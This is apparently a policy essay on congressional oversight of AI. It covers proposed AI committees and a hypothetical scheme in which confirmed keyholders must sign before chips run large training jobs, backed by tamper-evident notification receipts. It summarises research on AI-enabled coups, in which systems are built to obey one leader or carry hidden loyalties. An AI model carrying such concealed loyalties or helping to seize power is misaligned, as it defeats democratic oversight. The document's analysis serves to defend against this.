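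That omission would matter because a new AI committee would not automatically have access to the NSA's benchmarks. Congress would have to give it a right to the information, cleared staff, secure rooms and rules for sharing secrets with other members. The Senate did much of this for its intelligence committee in Resolution 400. Without similar provisions, an AI committee would have to ask the intelligence committees or the agencies for anything classified, and either could refuse.

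Van Hollen's proposed joint committee resembles the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy only in form. The atomic committee got its power from its control of legislation and its right to information, but Van Hollen would leave legislation to others. His committee would probably be weaker as a result, but also less able to impose a single enthusiastic view of the technology on both chambers.

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg (2026) criticize the nine AI forums that Schumer organized in 2023. Technology executives spoke to senators there, but reporters and the public could not attend, and the Senate released no comprehensive record. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed to the later failure of several bills. Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations, which may explain as much of the failure or more.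 But the forums dealt with general policy, so most of what senators heard could have been public. A committee with access to real secrets could easily fall into the same habit and meet in private on subjects that need no protection.

**Objections from existing committees**

Committee leaders have shown little enthusiasm for an AI panel, according to an Associated Press report published by the Florida television station WFTV. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense." Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the health, education and labor committee, did not immediately endorse the idea, though he thought Congress was far behind on AI. In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against an AI panel to protect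 their jurisdictions.

These leaders may be right, even though they have an obvious interest in keeping their power. Commerce already handles AI bills, and a new panel could spend its first year hiring staff and arguing over which documents it may see. The atomic committee's record is another reason to leave the subject with several committees. Luján replies that no existing committee can see the whole subject. That is a persuasive argument for coordination, but a weaker one for taking bills or secret files away from committees that know how to handle them.

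### What Congress has decided for January

When Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on December 1, and he had not said whether he supported a joint committee. On December 4, the Associated Press reported that lawmakers had not decided whether to create a Senate AI committee.

Reports differ on whether Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, is creating a House select committee on AI. Solender and Curi wrote on November 30 that he "is creating" one. A day later, Lau and colleagues called the shape of the effort unclear and said only that Jeffries had declined in October to rule out such a committee. Their more cautious account seems safer until he announces one. On December 3 he announced a new body for January, but *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Statement Announcing House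 Democratic Task Force* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2026) describes it as a task force on corruption, accountability and litigation.

The House already has some less formal groups on AI. House Democrats have their own commission, which Jeffries set up after complaining that Republicans had abandoned a bipartisan task force, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission*, from the Office of Representative Lofgren. In November, two Democrats and a Republican launched a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which attracted more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to find out why by asking its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies.

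Neither group can issue a subpoena. The caucus may hear about an accident quickly if its contacts are willing to talk, but those contacts can't lawfully share classified details just because members ask. They would also have reasons to slant their accounts, and members would have few documents to check those accounts against.

The existing committees can investigate more aggressively without a new panel. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) includes a statement from Himes promising that the Intelligence Committee will pursue the Nvidia questions "next year and beyond." Democratic chairs could also subpoena the testing framework that the White House has refused to publish. The administration might claim executive privilege, and a court fight could easily outlast the models' time on the market.

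## A notification and review scheme for compute keyholders

Several researchers have suggested rules for AI based on the law that governs covert action. Most want oversight of how the government uses AI, and the main proposals do not explain how legislators would oversee people who hold keys to chips.

### What researchers have proposed

In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former National Security Council lawyer, made the proposal closest to the existing law. She would have the president sign an "AI Determination" before an agency used a high-risk AI tool, meaning one that poses a significant risk of killing people or that could seriously damage foreign or military relations if exposed. The president would describe the tool, name the agencies that may use it, and conclude that it was lawful, necessary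 and worth the risk.

Congressional committees would hear about it soon after the president signed, and the president would have to keep them informed of failures and major changes. Unlike the covert action law, this version would not clearly require notice before the tool was in use. If presidents found this too much work, Cabinet officials could sign instead.

In her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, Deeks explains that ordinary oversight may fail because agencies already make decisions in secret and increasingly rely on AI systems whose reasoning their own officials can't follow. Her summary of the book for Just Security, also titled *The Double Black Box*, suggests a joint committee on AI whose permanent staff would give Congress its own experts. She also looks to foreign allies, state governments and technology companies for help with oversight, since they sometimes know about secret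 programs and can refuse to cooperate. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports on a 2026 lecture in which she said that Congress agrees on procedures more easily than on substantive limits, but that she expected only small steps unless there was a major crisis.

Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, agreed that reporting to Congress would help but saw a practical problem. The covert action law is designed for separate operations that can be reported one by one, whereas an AI system on a battlefield may run all day. Congress would have to decide which of the system's decisions or failures it wanted to hear about. Patel also doubted that AI companies, which promote the use of AI in national security, would restrain the agencies.

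The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, partly solves the first problem. It would require the Secretary of Defense to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the military first used a new category of high-consequence AI, such as autonomous weapons, or up to 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. Requiring notice by category keeps the number of reports manageable, but the military could apparently add a much more powerful system to an existing category without notifying the committees again.

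*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress approve major government uses of AI as well as receive notice of them. Congress would ban each AI system from sensitive government work, perhaps including criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, until it passed a law allowing that system. A new congressional office would advise members, with majority, minority, and shared staff and secure computers for studying classified systems. The proposal would authorize testing and development in advance, so the approval requirement would not cover training runs.

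In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are more concerned with preventing a small group from seizing power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, but the paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace those people. A leader might have AI systems that obey only him, secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that others use, or keep the most powerful systems for a few allies.

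Under one proposal, AI projects should report how they use compute and what their systems can do. If that information is too dangerous to publish, projects should still share it with several legislators from every major party, and with officials, employees and auditors. Regulators could also require approval for some dangerous developments. Within a project, research that used more compute could need approval from more people. If a country combined its AI work in one project, legislative committees and courts would oversee it, and the legislature might have to approve the most serious decisions.

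These sign-offs would be rules a company or agency applied to itself, so a determined leader could order employees to ignore them. Locks on the chips would be harder to bypass. Sastry and colleagues describe such locks, which they call multiparty control, but do not explain how legislators would check the people with the keys.

### Five keyholders and one training run

The scheme below combines these ideas with lessons from intelligence oversight. It is a design exercise that nobody has adopted or tested, and all its numbers are assumptions.

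Five officials hold keys, and three of them must sign before a large training run can start. The president nominates all five and the Senate confirms them for staggered ten-year terms, with one term ending every two years. One committee in each chamber oversees them, and neither committee is responsible for promoting AI. On each committee, each party has its own technical staff with security clearances, as in O'Keefe's proposed office.

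Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. In tests, its previous, smaller model gave useful help with a dangerous pathogen experiment in 12 of 200 attempts. The developer predicts that better safeguards will reduce this to fewer than 1 in 200, even though the new model will know more. The decision would go like this:

1. On day 0 the developer sends the keyholders a file with its plan, its reasons for thinking the run is safe, its test results and the hazardous methods, including the prompts that produced the 12 answers. A named executive signs a statement that the file is complete. The public learns that a developer has applied and roughly how large the run would be.
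2. The keyholders' staff spend three weeks checking the file and repeating some of the tests. On day 21 the keyholders take a first vote and approve the run 3–2. All five write down their reasons.
3. That day they send the complete file to both committees, including the votes and dissents. The committees' computers return a digital receipt, and a 14-day wait begins.
4. The committees' staff read the file and question the developer and the keyholders. A staffer notices that the testers never let the smaller model search the internet, although people using the new model could.
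5. On day 28 a member from the minority party files a dated objection about the missing test. It goes to all five keyholders and stays in the file.
6. On day 35 the keyholders vote again, as they do on every run. If one of the original three now refuses and neither dissenter has changed sides, the chips won't start. If three sign, training begins and the keyholders publish the vote.
7. The permission on the chips expires every 30 days. Before renewing it, the keyholders test the partly trained model and send the results to the committees.
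8. Six months after the run ends, auditors who had no part in the decision compare the file with the developer's original records. They report to both committees.
9. The rest of the file becomes public on a fixed timetable, except for the hazardous methods.

The second vote takes place even when nobody objects. If a member's objection could force a vote, a legislator would be changing the keyholders' legal duties without passing a law, which is risky under *INS v. Chadha*. The member can only try to persuade the keyholders, but after a 3–2 vote, persuading one keyholder in the majority would change the result.

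The auditors should also use records that the developer didn't write. Ansari considers it possible today to monitor compute use through cloud companies' billing and usage data, such as chip-hours and power draw. These records could show that a run was far larger than the developer claimed. If a developer has its own data center, the auditors would have no cloud bills to check, and electricity use alone would not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

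If all the chips sat idle during the 14-day wait, the developer would lose about $67 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, compared with a cost of $432 million for the run itself. It could avoid most of that loss by applying before the chips were available or by using them for smaller jobs in the meantime.

### Who sees what

| Step | Decision | Reasons | Test results | Hazardous methods |
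|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | None yet | Developer and keyholders | Developer, keyholders and their staff | Developer's safety staff, keyholders and two of their testers |
| First vote | Keyholders and developer | Keyholders add their own | No change | No change |
| Notice | All members of both committees | All members of both committees | All members of both committees | Nobody new; the committees' copies stay locked |
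| Staff review | Cleared staff too | Cleared staff too | Cleared technical staff too | Four technical staff, two from each party; committee leaders on request |
| Objection | No change | Keyholders and both committees read the objection | The objection may cite them | The objection may cite them only by item number |
| Second vote | The public | The public gets a general statement | No change | No change |
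| Audit | Already public | Auditors | Auditors | Two auditors |
| Publication | Already public | In full after one year, except dangerous details | Overall scores after one year; safe details after five | No fixed date; a review every five years |

Under this arrangement, a member can learn that the smaller model helped in 12 of 200 attempts and ask why, without seeing the prompts. The four technical staff do see the prompts, so they can tell whether the summary is fair. Other members have to trust them, but if the two parties' experts disagree, members know where to ask questions.

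The arrangement also brings in outsiders before the run starts, when they can still improve the decision. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* notes that secrecy limits how many people develop a policy, which can make the policy worse and help officials hide their mistakes later.

### Proof that the committees got the file

After the strikes on Iran in June 2025, the White House and Democrats disagreed about whether officials had properly tried to reach the Democratic leaders. A digital record could settle a similar dispute over attempts to reach keyholders.

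The record would use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash when the function is a good one. The receipt would work as follows:

1. The keyholders calculate the hash of the file. Each of them includes it in the message they sign to approve the run.
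2. They send an encrypted copy to the committees. The committees' computers open it, calculate the hash themselves, and return a signed message with the hash and the time. This is the receipt.
3. The keyholders add the receipt to a log. Each entry has its own hash, calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash: *hₙ* = *H*(*entryₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*).
4. The chips start only if they have three signatures and a receipt, all with the same file hash, and 14 days have passed.

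If an official changed entry 40 in a log of 100, the entry's hash would no longer match the one used to calculate entry 41's hash. To hide the change, the official would have to recalculate every later hash. That would change the final hash, and anyone who had saved the original would notice. The keyholders could publish the final hash every day without revealing the files.

The log is therefore tamper-evident, meaning people can alter it but can't hide that they did. Ansari thinks this is also the right standard for the hardware, and compares it to how international inspectors verify nuclear programs. Making chips completely tamper-proof is probably unrealistic against a hostile government.

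Web browsers already use a similar check. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has generally rejected new website security certificates that lack signed receipts from public logs. Nobody has built the underlying mechanism for AI chips, and checking for a receipt would add one more signature to it.

**Preventing a veto**

The committees' computers would have to issue receipts automatically, even for a file that looked incomplete. If they could reject a file, whoever programmed them could block a run. Staff would instead report missing pages during the 14 days.

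The majority and the minority on each committee would each have a computer, and the chips would require a receipt from each of the four. This would prevent a president or a chair from leaving out the other party. If a computer did not send a receipt within 24 hours, the chips would instead accept a signed statement from the log's independent operators that the file had been available for download. Switching off a computer to stop a run would therefore cause only a one-day delay.

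A receipt proves only that a particular file reached a particular computer, not that the file was accurate or that anyone read it. Receipts would be useful if keyholders tried to leave members out of a notification, but much less useful if keyholders told members something false, as the CIA did about its prisoners.

### Would the courts allow it?

No court has considered a receipt like this, but there are good precedents for making officials report a decision and wait. In *Sibbach v. Wilson* (1941), the Supreme Court approved a law under which new rules for federal courts took effect only after the attorney general had reported them to Congress and the session had ended. In *Chadha*, the Court distinguished that law from a legislative veto because Congress could stop the rules only by passing another law. During the scheme's 14-day wait, Congress could likewise stop a decision only by passing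 a law.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 is an even closer precedent. A federal agency's new rule can't take effect until the agency sends it to both chambers of Congress and the Government Accountability Office. Agencies have sometimes skipped this step, and many courts have said they lack the power to enforce it. Chips that checked for a receipt of notification would enforce a similar requirement for compute without a lawsuit.

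An opponent would probably rely on *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), where the Supreme Court struck down part of a budget law because it gave the Comptroller General, whom Congress could remove, a role in deciding spending cuts. A computer that belongs to Congress would also help carry out a law if a company needed its signature to train a model. The best reply is that signing, unlike the Comptroller General's role, requires no judgment, because the computer must sign everything it receives. If a court rejected that argument, Congress could have the independent log operators issue every receipt.

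Presidents might also object that this scheme leaves them no room to delay notice. They claim constitutional authority over national security information, and the covert action law allows them some delay. The objection is weak when a private company wants to train a commercial model, but much stronger when the military wants to train one in secret during a war. For military runs, Congress could let the president send the file only to the Gang of Eight, with a receipt from each party's leaders. A court would probably uphold the receipt requirement for commercial runs, but its decision on military runs is hard to predict.

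### An honest mistake

The missing internet test shows how the scheme could work when everyone wants the right answer. After the objection, the keyholders' staff repeat the 200 attempts with internet access, and the smaller model now helps in 40 of them. One of the three keyholders who approved the run withdraws support, and the developer has to improve its safeguards before applying again.

If the staff miss the problem, the keyholders can still catch it after 30 days, when they test the partly trained model. If the model gives much more help than the developer predicted, they can refuse to renew its permission. The developer would lose money, but the keyholders would have found the problem before the model was finished.

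The scheme would fail if everyone relied on the same bad test. Suppose the testers had asked only about well-known pathogens, but the model's most dangerous advice concerned obscure ones. Adding more reviewers would not help, because the file would show no sign of the problem.

Staff therefore need money and computers to design tests, and permission to read other people's results. O'Keefe expects his proposed office to run some tests but rely heavily on outside ones, so its experts would need to judge whether those tests were sound.

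### Keyholders captured by a developer

Suppose that three keyholders expect to work for the developer when they leave office. They accept its forecast without asking for evidence and vote to approve the run. The other two object, and both committees receive their dissents on day 21. The dissenters have read the same file and can point committee staff to its weakest parts, so the committees get a far better warning than they usually get from an intelligence agency.

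The committees can't stop the run themselves. They can question the three keyholders and tell the public that they object, and Congress could pass a law, though probably not in 14 days. If all three keyholders still sign on day 35, the run starts. The committees get two more chances to persuade them during the 90-day run, when the permission comes up for renewal. The audit could later uncover a false statement by the developer and lead to prosecution, but someone might have copied the finished model by then.

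If the developer captures all five keyholders, none of them will dissent. If each keyholder had an independent 10 percent chance of being captured, the chance of at least three being captured would be less than 1 percent. But keyholders from the same small profession, whose best future employers are the same few companies, could easily be captured together.

The committees would then have to find evidence outside the file. They could compare the file with those from rival developers, repeat a random sample of the tests, or hear from an employee who knew that the company had left out bad results. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels for such employees and protection from retaliation. Banning officials from working for the developers for several years after leaving office would also reduce the temptation to favor them, but would make it harder to recruit people who understand the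 technology.

### A president, the keyholders and both chambers

The hardest case is when the president, three keyholders and the majority in both chambers are on the same side. Suppose the president wants to train a model to search government records for crimes. O'Keefe describes a similar system and warns that officials could use it to investigate their opponents while ignoring their allies. The president's three keyholders approve the run, and the committee chairs decide not to look into it.

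The chips would still require a receipt from the minority's computers, so its members would get the file on the same day as the majority. Their staff might notice that the training data included lists of political donors. They could file an objection, and any two senators could force a closed session. A member could also describe the purpose of the run in a speech without fear of prosecution.

These steps might embarrass the president, but they wouldn't stop the run. The president could also persuade the majority to repeal the law, order a chipmaker to remove the check with a software update, or use government chips that never had it. Repeal would be public, and the chipmaker's engineers would know about the update. Forethought argues that such obstacles are useful even if a determined leader could overcome them, because some people would try to seize power only if it were easy. That is plausible,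 but it means the scheme works best against less determined leaders.

The keyholders' terms would provide more protection. Because one term ends every two years, a president would normally fill only two seats in four years, one short of the three needed to approve a run. A president who won a second term would usually fill the third. The protection would disappear if the president could fire keyholders at will, and the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to prevent that.

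Requiring all five signatures would be safer, but it would give every keyholder a veto over every run in the country. Three of five is a reasonable compromise for commercial runs. There is a good case for requiring four for government runs, where the danger of a president abusing the model is greater.

### Where AI differs from intelligence

The Senate committee knew to ask the CIA for the cables that exposed its detention program because the agency had written them, but a keyholder's most important evidence would belong to a private company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies using advanced AI internally might acquire powers usually associated with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and cyberweapons, without democratic checks. A committee that could question only the keyholders would learn little about a model the developer had never shown the keyholders.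 The law would also have to give the committees access to the developer's original test records.

Few legislators could judge those records alone. A model that gives no harmful answers in 200 test attempts may still be unsafe. If the true rate were 1.5 percent, testers would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing none, and a million similar attempts by users would produce about 15,000 harmful answers. Each member needs someone on staff who can do this calculation, even if the member can't.

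Delays are a problem mainly after training. A 14-day wait is manageable for a run that takes months, but a decision about running a finished model may be needed within hours. If hackers attacked hospitals, officials might want to use a restricted model that night to find the flaw. The keyholders could approve such emergency uses in advance, with limits on who may use the model and for how long. The chips would still need three signatures and a receipt for each use, but both could arrive within minutes if the law shortened the 24-hour fallback. The staff would review the decision afterward.

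Permission would end after 72 hours unless the keyholders voted to extend it. This limit matters because presidents have used the emergency exception for arms sales that were hardly urgent. The limit would only partly answer Patel's objection about systems that run all day. For those systems, the committees would not have to approve anything. They would get regular reports on failures, major changes and a random sample of uses, but they could easily miss a rare abuse.

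### Another group with power over AI

Critics could object that this scheme creates the problem it is supposed to solve. It would involve two committees, their staff and the people who run the receipt computers, and any of them might try to block a competitor or use a secret for their own benefit.

The scheme largely prevents legislators from formally blocking a run, because no member can withhold a receipt, an objection has no legal force, and the 14-day wait ends without a vote. Informal blocking is harder to prevent. A committee that controls the keyholders' budget could privately tell them to refuse a run, much as members of Congress stall arms sales with informal holds. The keyholders could log every contact with a legislator and publish a list of these contacts after each decision. That would discourage threats, but it wouldn't reveal conversations that both sides wanted to hide.

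Misuse is a more serious danger. Sastry and colleagues note that collecting information about compute in one place creates an attractive target, and that someone could take over a remote shutdown mechanism to disable computers. The committees' copies of the files would create the first risk, because a foreign spy who broke in might find hazardous methods from every major developer. To limit the damage, each committee could store those methods on a separate offline computer after receiving the file, then delete its copies after the audit, while the keyholders kept the originals. The committees should never receive a model's weights, since they can review a decision without running the model.

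The best general reply comes from Forethought, which recommends sharing even dangerous AI capabilities with several trusted groups, because a single group with exclusive access could use them to take power. That argument supports telling legislators from both parties about the keyholders' decisions and evidence, but it gives much less support for showing many of them the hazardous methods.
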